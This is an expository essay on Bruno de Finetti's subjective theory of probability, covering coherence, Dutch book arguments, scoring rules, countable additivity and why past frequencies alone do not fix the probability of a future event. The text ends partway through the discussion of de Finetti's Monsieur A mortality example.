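# De Finetti's subjective theory of probability, and why past frequencies alone cannot fix the probability of future events when a process changes

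## What the probability of a single future event could mean

In the subjective theory of probability, a probability is the degree to which one person, at one moment, believes that something will happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) gave the theory its best-known form. He held that there is no true probability in the world for that belief to match, and that the only logical requirement is that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. The theory is one side of an old dispute over what probability statements mean. It matters most for forecasting, where people want to know how far past outcomes settle the probability of the next one, including when the process that produces them may be changing.

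In an invented example, a town's records show that its river flooded in 10 of the past 100 years. Using that 10 per cent frequency as the probability of a flood next year is often sensible, but it requires assuming that next year will resemble the recorded years in the respects that matter for floods, and the records do not contain that assumption. If a dam upstream went into service last month, or loggers have cleared the hillsides, few people in the town would still bet by the 10 per cent figure, even though the recorded frequency is unchanged.

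The mathematics of probability does not determine the probability of a single future event. The standard axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, have three rules at their core: probabilities are never negative, a certain event has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that these axioms leave the starting values open, except for certain and impossible events. It distinguishes three things people may mean by a probability: how strongly the evidence supports a statement, a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks (as in "a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years"), or how confident somebody is that a statement is true, which is the only one of the three that de Finetti accepted.

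### The basic terms

An *event* is a single, well-defined occurrence that either happens or does not, such as rain in Rome tomorrow. When someone groups events into a series, each event is a *trial*, such as the tenth toss in a series of coin tosses. The grouping is a choice, so the same event can be a trial in more than one series. A flood on a river next year can belong to a series covering that river year by year, or to one covering every river in the region.

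The *frequency* of an outcome is the fraction of a finite group of trials in which it occurred. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the frequency of heads is 0.7, and everyone who counts correctly will get the same number.

A *limiting frequency* is the value, if there is one, that the frequency approaches as the trials continue without end. For example, the share of whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 7 approaches 1/7 as n grows, so the limiting frequency is 1/7. Nobody observes such a limit in physical trials, and changing any finite number of results, even the first million, leaves it the same. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, gave an example from insurance. If all the children born in a country are listed in order of birth, and infant mortality keeps falling towards zero, the limiting frequency of death before the age of one is zero. Mortality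 may still be high for many years, so no insurance company could base its premiums on the limit.

Two events are *independent* when the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. With two tosses of a fair coin, the probability of heads twice is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and knowing the result of the first toss leaves the probability of heads on the second at 1/2. Draws from a pack of cards without replacement are not independent. The probability that the second card is red is 26/52 before any card is drawn, and 25/51 once the first card has turned out red.

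A series is *stationary* when its joint probabilities (those of combinations, such as rain on two successive days) stay the same if the whole series shifts in time. Suppose that rain has probability 0.5 on the first day, and that each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8. The probability of rain on any two successive days is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The series is stationary, but its days are not independent, since independence would make this probability 0.25. A series can also be independent without being stationary, such as tosses of a row of coins, each more heavily weighted towards heads than the last. A river's floods are also non-stationary if they become more likely as its catchment loses forest. The definitions of stationarity and independence both rely on probabilities, so neither explains what a probability is.

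### Probability as a frequency

One way to ground these numbers in fact is to define a probability as a frequency. Corrado Gini, who dominated Italian statistics in the 1920s and 1930s, held a finite version of this view. According to *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996), Gini took the probability of a phenomenon to be its frequency among all the cases in which it could occur. These cases formed a finite collective, made up of all the cases on which people think it right to base their conduct. For the river, the probability of a flood would be the share of flood years among the years the town thinks it right to use for planning.

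Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician who developed his theory from 1919 onwards, started instead from endless series of trials. In *Théorie des probabilités. Fondements et applications*, von Mises (1932) defined a *collective* as such a series that meets two conditions. The frequency of each outcome must tend to a limit, and that limit must stay the same in every sub-series that a "place selection" picks out. A place selection is a rule that decides whether to keep a trial without using the result of that trial or any later one. Gamblers call such a rule a system, and the second condition amounts to saying that no system works. The rule may depend on position, such as keeping every fifth trial or every prime-numbered one. It may also depend on earlier results, such as keeping each trial that follows a zero or, in an example from the history-of-mathematics archive MacTutor, each trial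 that follows three ones in a row.

The condition rules out, for example, the sequence of whole numbers in their natural order. Odd and even numbers each have a limiting frequency of 1/2 in this sequence, as heads and tails do in repeated coin tosses. Taking only every fourth toss still gives half heads in the long run, but taking only every fourth whole number gives all even or all odd numbers, depending on the starting point. For von Mises, the odd numbers therefore have a limiting frequency but no probability.

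In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, von Mises also gave a mathematical reason for the condition. If an outcome has probability p, two such outcomes in succession should have probability p², but the existence of a limiting frequency does not guarantee this. In the alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the ones have a limiting frequency of 1/2, yet two ones never occur in succession. The condition cannot apply to every possible list of positions, because one such list contains exactly the positions of the ones. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland proved that the definition is consistent for any countable set of rules (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). For any chosen limiting frequencies, there are series that have them and keep them in the terms selected by each rule in the set. To the objection that all real series are finite, von Mises replied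 that geometry successfully uses infinite straight lines even though all real ones are finite.

Von Mises told his French audience that a named individual has no probability of surviving the year. Only a class has one, such as forty-year-old men born in France whose work is not dangerous. Each man belongs to many classes, and their probabilities of survival can differ. Yap (2022) cites the maxim that sums up this view: first the collective, then the probability. Von Mises also refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth. He saw nothing wrong with the refusal, since physicists define energy without trying to cover everything the word means in conversation.

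On these terms, the town's question has no answer as it stands. The town can ask about a collective of river-years, but only by assuming that its river-years form one, which may be false. If wet and dry decades alternated forever, selecting only the years in wet decades would raise the limiting frequency, so the series would fail the second condition even if its overall frequency were steady. Von Mises presented this as a boundary of the theory. De Finetti thought the boundary excluded the guidance about future events that people want from a probability.

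### De Finetti and his work

De Finetti, the son of Italian parents in Innsbruck, entered the Polytechnic of Milan at 17 to study engineering, switched to mathematics and graduated in 1927. He never took a course in probability. Cifarelli and Regazzini trace his interest to a biologist's paper on Mendelian heredity, which led him to do research that Gini published in 1926. He then worked for Gini in Rome until 1931 at the Istituto Centrale di Statistica, the new national statistics office, which Gini headed. After that he was an actuary in Trieste with the insurer Assicurazioni Generali. According to Piccinini, di Poppa and Arden (2004), in *Guide to the Bruno de Finetti Papers, 1924-2000*, he worked there on automating the company's systems with IBM machines while also teaching probability at the university. He came first in a competition for a chair in the 1930s, but a fascist law barred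 unmarried men from the post. The biographers disagree on the dates, but both accounts say he had to wait until after the war. He taught in Rome from 1954 until he retired in 1976.

De Finetti developed his main ideas early. In 1928, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna, he presented results on exchangeable events, those for which a person judges that the order of successes and failures makes no difference. In 1930 and 1931 he published several papers on foundations, including the philosophical *Probabilismo* and the more mathematical *Sul significato soggettivo della probabilità* ("On the subjective meaning of probability"). In 1935 he lectured at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris, where von Mises had argued the opposite view a few years before. The lectures were published in 1937 as *La prévision: ses lois logiques, ses sources subjectives* ("Foresight: its logical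 laws, its subjective sources"), the most influential of his early works. His treatise *Teoria delle probabilità* appeared in 1970, and the English translation, *Theory of Probability*, in 1974. English-speaking statisticians had hardly heard of him before the 1950s, when the American statistician L. J. Savage introduced his writings to them. De Finetti later credited Savage with ending the view of his work as "a blasphemous but harmless heresy".

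In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already defined probability as degree of belief. Galavotti recounts in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti* that the essay appeared only in 1931, after Ramsey's death. De Finetti arrived at the idea independently.

### What "probability does not exist" denies

In the preface to the 1974 edition, de Finetti printed his thesis in capitals: PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST. The preface, which the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles reproduces with notes, groups objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. He was denying the existence of *chance*, a probability that exists in the world independently of anyone's belief, as the mass of a coin does. Whether the river floods next year is a fact, and so is how often it flooded in the past. But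 for de Finetti there is no further fact about its probability of flooding, such as 10 per cent, that a forecaster could get right or wrong.

People often take de Finetti's slogan as a rejection of probability itself. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects to this reading and to a milder one by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that probability probably does not exist but that it is useful to act as if it did. Costa argues that this would make probability a convenient fiction, whereas de Finetti regarded it as the logic of coherent belief. This seems right, since opinions are real, people act on them, and a person's conflicting opinions can lose them money. Costa also discusses the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two rational people with the same information should ideally hold the same probabilities.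 De Finetti did not go that far. He accepted in 1933 that in some cases the reasons for a value are so natural that all sensible people settle on it, but he still counted the value as subjective.

The slogan also does not depend on whether the world is deterministic. In the preface's example, someone guessing the digits in a table should have the same probabilities whether the digits are random or are the 2001st to the 3000th decimals of π, which are certain and can be computed with enough patience. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who also opposed frequency theories, took the opposite view of a similar case. He argued that the 10,000th figure of the number e either is a 5 or is not, and that because mathematics settles which, the probability is 1 or 0, not 0.1. Bayesian Spectacles sides with de Finetti and argues that nobody should have to reason from all of pure mathematics about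 a digit when nobody has to reason from all of physics about a coin toss. For de Finetti, only the forecaster's uncertainty matters, and it can concern the past as well as the future. A historian can therefore have a probability for a flood in a year whose records are lost.

One of the two claims behind de Finetti's position is that coherence is the only logical constraint on probabilities. A set of probabilities is *coherent* when no combination of bets priced at those probabilities is certain to lose money. Someone who gives a flood a probability of 10 per cent must give no flood 90 per cent, but 40 and 60 per cent would be just as coherent. De Finetti compared coherence with formal logic, which requires anyone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes to conclude that Socrates is a snake, but doesn't help them find out what Socrates is.

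The other claim is that past frequencies bear on a forecast only through a further judgement about how the past trials are related to the next one. De Finetti illustrated this in 1933 with the budget for a new business. Conditions in similar businesses are a guide only so far as they seem likely to recur. Where they do not, whoever draws up the budget will use the conditions that do seem likely, however unusual. The judgement de Finetti had in mind for coin tosses is exchangeability, but a river whose catchment is changing requires a different one, and a record of ten floods in a hundred years is not enough to determine which.

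## How betting prices yield the laws of probability

Coherence is a condition on numbers, so de Finetti needed a way to put a number on an opinion. He and Ramsey both measured a belief by what a person is prepared to do because of it, specifically by how they are prepared to bet. Ramsey rejected measuring a belief by the strength of the feeling that accompanies it, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is sure that it will nourish him and not poison him, yet he has no strong feelings about it.

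### The price of a bet

In the lectures published in 1937, de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price p at which that person would exchange a guaranteed sum pS for a sum S payable only if the event occurs. The person names p, and then an opponent chooses the stake S, which can be positive or negative. Suppose a resident of the river town names a price of 0.1 for a flood next year. If the opponent chooses a stake of 100 euros, the resident pays 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if the river floods. If the opponent chooses −100 euros, the resident receives 10 euros and must pay out 100 if the river floods.

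The resident has to name the price without knowing whether they will buy or sell the bet. Otherwise they would name a price below what they think the bet is worth if buying, and above it if selling. Gillies compares this to asking a share dealer for the value of a share without revealing whether one wants to buy or sell, though real dealers protect themselves by quoting two prices. The stake also has to be small compared with the person's wealth. If someone with savings of £500 had to price a £500 bet on tomorrow's rain, the risk of losing their savings would affect the price as well as their opinion about the rain.

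De Finetti had his students use the method to price the results of Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who knew the most about football and nearly always did best. De Finetti regarded the exact numbers as a useful fiction, like the exact lengths in a surveyor's calculation, rather than something people carry in their heads. He thought the fiction was harmless as long as nobody took the answer to be more precise than the opinions that went into it.

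### A certain loss

Suppose one of the students prices a home win at 0.5, a draw at 0.4 and an away win at 0.3. The opponent sets a stake of 1 euro on each result. The student pays 1.20 euros for three tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1 euro, and so loses 20 cents whatever the result. If the prices are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the opponent sets each stake at −1 euro, and the student collects 90 cents and pays out 1 euro. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss.

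The same argument works for any number of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. Let the prices be p₁, ..., pₙ and the stakes S₁, ..., Sₙ. The person pays p₁S₁ + ... + pₙSₙ in all and receives Sᵢ if outcome i occurs, so their gain in that case is

Gᵢ = Sᵢ − (p₁S₁ + ... + pₙSₙ).

If the opponent sets every stake to S, the person gains S × (1 − (p₁ + ... + pₙ)) whichever outcome occurs. This is a loss if the prices add up to more than 1 and S is positive, or if they add up to less than 1 and S is negative. The person can therefore avoid a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly 1. No price can be negative either, because the person would then be paying someone to take a ticket and might also have to pay out on it.

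That proves the condition necessary. To see that it is also sufficient, suppose that the prices are non-negative and sum to 1, and let the opponent choose any stakes at all. Multiply each possible gain by the price of the outcome that produces it, and add the results:

p₁G₁ + ... + pₙGₙ = (p₁S₁ + ... + pₙSₙ) − (p₁ + ... + pₙ)(p₁S₁ + ... + pₙSₙ) = 0.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the gains. If every gain were negative, the average would be negative too, but it is zero. Therefore the person does not lose in at least one outcome, and the opponent has no Dutch book.

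The addition law follows from comparing two sets of bets. A home win, a draw and an away win are exclusive and exhaustive, so their prices sum to 1. The same is true of "the home side avoids defeat" and "away win". The price of the home side avoiding defeat must therefore equal the price of a home win plus the price of a draw. All three rules at the core of Kolmogorov's axioms are thus conditions for avoiding a certain loss.

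The rule that a certain event has probability 1 depends on what counts as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several versions, from one that covers only the truths of propositional logic to one that covers every necessary truth. The widest version favours Jeffreys's view of the digits of e, since the truths of mathematics are usually counted as necessary. De Finetti's view of the digits of π requires a narrower version, in which the possible outcomes are those the person cannot yet rule out.

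### Bets with a condition

Someone may want a bet on a flood next year to count only if the winter is wet. De Finetti defined the *conditional probability* of E given F, written P(E | F), as the price a person would name for a bet on E that is called off, with all money returned, if F does not occur. Ramsey remarked that such bets were common in the eighteenth century.

Coherence ties this price to two others. Write q for the person's price on E and F both occurring, q′ for the conditional price of E given F, and q″ for the price of F. The *multiplication law* is that q = q′q″. In Gillies's proof, the opponent sets a stake of +1 on the bet on both, −1 on the conditional bet and −q′ on the bet on F. The opponent's gain is then as follows:

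- If E and F both occur, it is (q − 1) + (1 − q′) + q′(1 − q″) = q − q′q″.
- If F occurs without E, it is q − q′ + q′(1 − q″) = q − q′q″.
- If F does not occur, the conditional bet is void and the gain is q − q′q″.

The gain is the same in all three cases. If q is greater than q′q″, the opponent is certain to win, and if q is smaller, the opponent wins by reversing the sign of every stake. The person is safe from a certain loss only when q = q′q″. Gillies also uses the same kind of weighted average as before to prove the converse, that prices obeying the law cannot lead to a certain loss.

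Some numbers make the trap easier to see. Suppose that the resident prices a wet winter at 0.2, a flood given a wet winter at 0.4, and the combination of a wet winter and a flood at 0.1, when the law requires 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With stakes of 100, −100 and −40 euros, the resident's gains in euros are these:

| | Buys ticket on wet winter with flood | Sells conditional ticket on flood | Sells ticket on wet winter | Total |
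|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet winter, flood | −10 + 100 | +40 − 100 | +8 − 40 | −2 |
| Wet winter, no flood | −10 | +40 | +8 − 40 | −2 |
| No wet winter | −10 | void | +8 | −2 |

Kolmogorov defined conditional probability as the ratio P(E and F) / P(F), which makes the multiplication law true by definition. Gillies prefers de Finetti's treatment because de Finetti proves what would otherwise be a substantial assumption. His treatment also gives conditional probability a meaning that doesn't depend on the ratio, since a person can name a price for a conditional bet even when the condition has probability 0 and the ratio is undefined.

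*Bayes's theorem* is now a matter of writing the law down twice. The probability of E and F together equals P(E | F) × P(F), and it also equals P(F | E) × P(E). Hence, if P(E) is not zero,

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E).

If the resident corrects the faulty price to 0.08 and keeps 0.1 as the overall probability of a flood, the probability of a wet winter given a flood must be 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.8. The resident sets all these prices at the same time. It does not follow from the theorem alone that someone who later hears of a flood must move to 0.8. That requires a further argument about how opinions should change over time.

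### How much coherence leaves open

Since the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, every non-negative assignment that sums to 1 is coherent. The student may price the three results at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, and no opponent can exploit either set. Critics object that coherence therefore tolerates absurd opinions. A person also doesn't need an opinion about everything. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, points out that the definition of coherence applies to any collection of events, however incomplete, and that de Finetti proved that a coherent set of prices can always be extended to a larger collection and stay coherent.

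The prices already in place restrict the new ones, usually to an interval. Suppose someone gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.7 and rain on Sunday 0.6, and let x be their probability for rain on both days. Rain on Saturday only then has probability 0.7 − x, rain on Sunday only has 0.6 − x, and a dry weekend has the remaining x − 0.3. None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If x were 0.2, the opponent would sell the person the tickets for Saturday and Sunday for a total of 1.30 euros and buy the ticket for rain on both days for 20 cents. The person would be 1.10 euros down and could get back at most 1 euro.

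Any value of x in the interval is coherent, but the choice determines how rain on Saturday affects the forecast for Sunday. Dividing x by 0.7 gives the probability of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday, which can be anything from about 0.43 to about 0.86. At x = 0.42 the two days are independent, and the probability of rain on Sunday stays at 0.6 after a wet Saturday. At x = 0.6 a wet Saturday is strong evidence for a wet Sunday, and at x = 0.3 it is evidence against one. So a person can settle the probability of rain on each day without settling what one day's weather indicates about the next. Likewise, settling the probability of a flood in each year does not settle what a hundred years of floods indicate about the following year.

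### A penalty in place of a price

De Finetti later thought that betting was the wrong way to measure belief. In a 1981 paper that Gillies quotes, he wrote that betting belongs, strictly speaking, to the theory of games. A bettor's opponent may know more than the bettor or be easy to fool, and a shrewd bettor will take this into account when setting a price. De Finetti proposed instead a *proper scoring rule*, which sets penalties so that people expect to do best by stating their actual opinion.

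The simplest such rule is quadratic. The person states a number x for an event. If the event occurs the penalty is (1 − x)², and if it does not the penalty is x², in some small unit of money. Someone whose actual probability is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when x = p. A resident who thinks a flood has a probability of 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.09 for stating 0.1 and 0.13 for stating 0.3 to sound cautious. The squares are essential. If the penalty were the distance between x and the result (1 for a flood, 0 for none), the same resident would expect a penalty of 0.18 for stating 0.1 and only 0.10 for stating 0, so the rule would reward rounding every small probability down to zero.

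The penalty yields the same laws of probability as the bets did. A person is now incoherent if another set of numbers would give a smaller total penalty whatever happened. The student's prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 give a total penalty of 0.50 if the home side wins, 0.70 for a draw and 0.90 for an away win. Subtracting 1/15 from each price gives about 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, which sum to 1. This lowers the total penalty by about 0.013 for every result, so the student could have known before the match that the second set would do better.

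### Whether money measures belief

Both methods pay people in money, and the value of money to a person can vary for reasons unrelated to what they believe. Ramsey thought that people would worry about losing their savings if the stakes were large, and wouldn't bother to think if they were tiny. He therefore wanted to set the stakes in *utility*, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. Gillies doubts that anyone can construct such a measure, since it would have to compare, for instance, the pleasure of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. He thinks a moderate sum of money will do, large enough to make people think carefully but too small to harm them financially. De Finetti himself later allowed, in a 1964 footnote to his 1937 lectures, that a formulation in terms of expected utility, like Ramsey's, might be better.

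Even with a moderate stake, a person's betting price can differ from their degree of belief if the event itself changes what money is worth to them. Suppose the resident owns a house by the river, believes that a flood has a probability of 0.1, and would find an extra euro twice as useful after a flood as in a normal year. A ticket that pays 1 euro after a flood is worth buying at any price q for which 0.1 × 2 × (1 − q) exceeds 0.9 × q, which means any price up to about 18 cents. The resident's betting price is therefore 0.18 although their degree of belief is 0.1, and shrinking the stake to a few cents makes no difference. Under the quadratic penalty, the number that minimises the resident's expected loss of utility is also 0.18.

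Economists call a price of this kind a risk-neutral probability. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, interpret such probabilities as products of a person's probabilities and the *marginal utility* of money, which is the usefulness of one more euro. They argue that beliefs and utilities are inseparable and to some extent indeterminate, and that only their products can be observed in a market. Their argument supports de Finetti's original definition. The homeowner's prices must still sum to 1 and obey the multiplication law, since otherwise an opponent could make a certain profit. Bayes's theorem also still relates the prices to one another. Anyone predicting how the homeowner will bet or insure needs the 0.18 rather than the 0.1.

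The defence preserves the mathematics but weakens the link between price and belief. De Finetti wanted a probability to be a degree of belief, but the homeowner's price also reflects a need for cash. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, distinguishes four forms of the problem and concludes that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond the choices people make, which means that bets alone cannot always isolate a belief. They come closest when the bettor has no other stake in the event, as with a porter who prices a match between two clubs he doesn't support.

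### Whether bets can be added together

The sure-loss argument also assumes that a person who finds each of several bets acceptable will accept all of them together. The student with prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 might buy the first two tickets for 90 cents, then notice that buying the third for 30 cents would turn a gamble into a certain loss. The student could simply decline it. According to *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, this objection goes back to a 1978 article by Henry Kyburg and is prominent in Frederic Schick's "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" of 1986. Schwarz argues that someone who cares about the net result of all their transactions has no obvious reason to make every trade merely because each looks fair on its own.

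Bets can interfere with one another more drastically. In an example of Schwarz's, a person has already staked a large sum on not buying any more bets that day, and so will refuse every further ticket at any price. This refusal does not mean that the person considers every event impossible.

The usual reply is that the opponent and the lost money only serve to expose a fault in the prices. Someone who holds tickets on a home win, a draw and an away win is certain to receive 1 euro. The student values the same three tickets at 1.20 euros when considering them separately and at 1 euro when considering them together. These valuations conflict whether or not anybody exploits them.

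The reply is good for small sums, where owning one ticket hardly affects what another is worth. But it assumes that a package is worth the sum of its parts, an assumption close to the addition law it is meant to support. The quadratic penalty avoids the objection about refusing the last trade, because the person states all the numbers at once, but it still relies on adding up the penalties. The argument therefore shows that anyone who values small gains and losses additively must also have additive probabilities. A person who rejects that premise can escape the conclusion, but then cannot work out what two tickets are worth by pricing each of them.

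### Infinitely many events

The proofs so far yield *finite additivity*, the addition law for a finite number of exclusive events. Kolmogorov's system includes a stronger rule, *countable additivity*, which extends the law to an infinite list of exclusive events. Kolmogorov admitted that the stronger rule had no clear empirical meaning, since any observable process yields only finitely many outcomes, and he adopted it because it had proved useful. De Finetti refused to adopt it on the grounds of usefulness.

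His best-known example is a lottery over all the positive whole numbers in which every number has the same chance. Countable additivity rules this out, because the total would be infinite if each number had the same positive probability, and 0 instead of 1 if each had probability 0. Finite additivity allows each number to have probability 0 while the whole set has probability 1. One can construct such an assignment by spreading the probability evenly over the first n numbers and letting n grow, so that each number's probability becomes its limiting frequency, 0. Limiting frequencies are not countably additive either. De Finetti complained that countable additivity would force him to give some finite set of numbers at least 99 per cent of the probability, however little reason he had to favour them.

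Regazzini traces the dispute to open letters that de Finetti exchanged with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1930. Fréchet pointed to the theory of measure (the mathematics of lengths and areas), whose founders had accepted countable additivity and excluded the sets for which it failed. He proposed doing the same with probability, so that some events would have none. De Finetti answered that mathematicians may not decide by convention the properties of a concept that already has a meaning. If infinitely many events each have probability 0, it is still a substantive question whether we can expect one of them to happen, and a convention cannot answer it. He held that anyone who wanted countable additivity had to prove it necessary, as he had done for the finite rule.

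Jon Williamson offered such a proof in 1999. In his example, which Gillies reports, a sealed parcel in the next room contains a print-out of a positive whole number, and someone has to name a price for a ticket on each possible number. The number must have an upper limit, but nobody knows what it is, so an infinite list of prices is the most convenient way to express an opinion. Williamson adds the condition that only a finite amount of money changes hands. The finite argument already shows that the prices cannot sum to more than 1. If they sum to less than 1, as they would if every price were 0, an opponent can buy a ticket on every number for less than 1 euro in total and be certain to collect 1 euro.

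Gillies thinks this proves de Finetti wrong. He adds that small numbers are more likely than enormous ones in any realistic case, and that it is odd for a subjectivist to defend the uniform opinion, which belongs to the older view that equal ignorance demands equal probabilities. The last point seems unfair, because de Finetti wanted only to permit the uniform opinion, not require it. Regazzini, who sides with de Finetti, objects to betting on infinitely many events, because the gain from infinitely many bets has no definite meaning without further conditions that have nothing to do with what people mean by probability. Williamson's finite-money rule is such a condition, so the argument will persuade mainly those who already accept infinite sets of bets.

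Finite additivity causes problems even for people who never meet Williamson's opponent. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, shows that it exposes people to money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together drain a person's money. It can also leave people indifferent between two options when one is better in every possible case. Suppose a ticket in the lottery pays 1/n euros if the number n comes up. The ticket always pays something, but its holder is certain that the number will exceed any given limit, such as a million. They therefore value the ticket at less than every positive sum and are indifferent between the ticket and nothing. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, discusses another paradox, discovered by the mathematician Lester Dubins, and argues for a rule that blocks it but is much weaker than countable additivity.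 This rule also prohibits de Finetti's lottery. Howson leaves open whether to adopt Kolmogorov's stronger axiom.

Most applications do not depend on whether countable additivity is required. *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery* concludes that one can give it up for the lottery and keep it nearly everywhere else. But it matters for claims about limiting frequencies. Suppose someone judges the tosses of a coin to be independent, each with probability 1/2 of heads. Finite additivity alone implies that, after enough tosses, the frequency of heads will very probably stay close to 1/2 for as many further tosses as one specifies. Countable additivity is needed for the *strong law of large numbers*, which states that the frequency converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

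De Finetti showed in 1930 what can happen without countable additivity. Suppose a fair coin behaves normally up to some toss and lands tails every time after that, and his lottery picks the number of that toss. The change is certain to happen, but also certain to come after the first thousand tosses, the first million, or any other given number. Every finite run of tosses therefore has exactly the probability it would have with an ordinary fair coin, while the limiting frequency of heads is certain to be 0. Two people can agree on the probability of every record anyone could collect, and so on every bet anyone could settle, and still disagree completely about the limit.

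## What a frequency says about a single event

No record can determine a limiting frequency, so the river town has to use frequencies in finite groups of years. Coherence imposes one link between such a frequency and the probabilities of single events, but that link does not involve the past.

### The average of the probabilities

Take any n events, which need not be similar or independent. Let p₁, ..., pₙ be the probabilities that one person gives them. Let ω₀, ω₁, ..., ωₙ be the same person's probabilities that none of the events occurs, that exactly one does, and so on up to all n. Coherence requires that

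p₁ + ... + pₙ = 0 × ω₀ + 1 × ω₁ + 2 × ω₂ + ... + n × ωₙ.

To prove this, we can list every complete pattern of results, such as "the first and third events occur and the rest do not". By the addition law, the probability of an event is the total probability of the patterns in which it occurs. Adding up p₁ to pₙ therefore counts each pattern's probability once for every event that occurs in it. The patterns with exactly two occurrences have a total probability of ω₂, which is counted twice, giving the term 2 × ω₂. The other terms arise in the same way.

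The right-hand side is the number of occurrences the person expects. Dividing both sides by n shows that the average of the probabilities equals the *expected frequency*, which is the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. De Finetti used this identity in his 1937 lectures.

The weekend forecast from the previous section follows this rule. Rain has probability 0.7 on Saturday, 0.6 on Sunday and x on both days, so the probability of exactly one wet day is 1.3 − 2x. The expected number of wet days is (1.3 − 2x) + 2x = 1.3, whatever the value of x, so the expected frequency is 1.3/2 = 0.65.

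Someone who breaks the rule can accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a resident gives each of ten houses a probability of 0.2 of flooding next year, but expects three of them to flood and will pay 3 euros for a contract that pays 1 euro per flooded house. An opponent sells the resident this contract and buys ten tickets from the resident at 20 cents each, one for each house, that pay 1 euro if the house floods. The opponent pays 2 euros for the tickets and receives 3 for the contract. The payouts cancel however many houses flood, so the resident loses 1 euro.

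The frequency in the identity is that of the n events themselves. For the next ten years on the river, the average of the resident's ten probabilities must equal the frequency of floods they expect in those years. The 10 floods in the past 100 years are not in the equation, and adding them makes no difference. A resident who has read the record gives each past flood a probability of 1 and each past year without a flood a probability of 0, so the past adds 10 to both the sum of the probabilities and the expected number of floods, and the tens cancel. A resident who gives each of the next ten years a probability of 0.9 and expects nine floods is as coherent as one who gives each year 0.1 and expects one.

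### A secret ballot

The identity is most informative when someone knows the exact frequency but not which events occurred. In a secret ballot, one of de Finetti's examples, everyone learns the total but not how each person voted.

Suppose a council of ten has passed a motion by six votes to four. If an observer knows this result, the probabilities they give to each councillor having voted for the motion must add up to 6. An observer who cannot tell the councillors apart will give each of them 0.6. Another, who knows that six of them belong to the party that proposed the motion, might give those six 0.9 each and the other four 0.15 each, since 5.4 + 0.6 = 6. Giving the other four 0.3 each would be incoherent, because the total would be 6.6. Both observers know the same frequency, but only the first uses it as the probability for each councillor.

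Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science*, examine how forensic experts get from the frequency of a DNA profile to a probability about one unknown offender. The usual argument starts from the premises that the profile has a certain frequency in a population, that the offender belongs to that population, and that nothing else relevant is known about the offender. It concludes that the probability of the offender having the profile equals the frequency. They point out that this does not follow logically, although most people would accept it. They replace the third premise with an explicit judgement that the offender is, for the person making the assessment, as likely to have the profile as any other member of the population. The conclusion then follows by arithmetic. If two of three people have some property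 and all three are equally likely to be among the two, the three equal probabilities must add up to 2, so each is 2/3.

The calculation requires the frequency in the whole group to which the offender belongs. The three-person example gives that frequency, but Taroni and colleagues state their first premise for a sample. They warn that the frequency in a database only estimates the proportion in the population, so an expert who uses a database has to predict that proportion before making the comparison.

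They also equate the equal-probability premise with exchangeability, which is a stronger condition in larger groups. Suppose that two of four people, A, B, C and D, have a property. One observer considers all six possible pairs equally likely. Another is sure that the pair is either A and B or C and D, with probability 1/2 each. Both observers give each person a probability of 1/2 of having the property. But after learning that A has it, the first gives B a probability of 1/3, while the second is certain that B has it too. A known frequency and equal probabilities are therefore enough to determine the probability of each event separately, but not how learning one result changes the probability of another.

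### The death of Monsieur A

The frequency of future events is as uncertain as the events themselves. De Finetti's other example is the probability that Monsieur A will die within the year. Someone who answers 0.013, because mortality is 13 per 1,000, seems to have read the answer from a table. De Finetti divided the reasoning into three steps.

The first is to choose a class of people that includes Monsieur A, such as people of his age in his country. This requires judging which of his characteristics matter. The class is useful only if the person making the judgement can form an opinion about its mortality more easily than about Monsieur A himself.

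The second step is to predict the frequency of deaths in that class during the coming year. The table records the deaths of other people in earlier years, so applying its figure of 13 per 1,000 to people who are still alive is a prediction. De Finetti remarked that such a prediction generally assumes that the frequency will stay roughly constant. For mortality this is often a reasonable assumption, but it is still someone's opinion, and an epidemic or a new treatment would be a reason to give it up.

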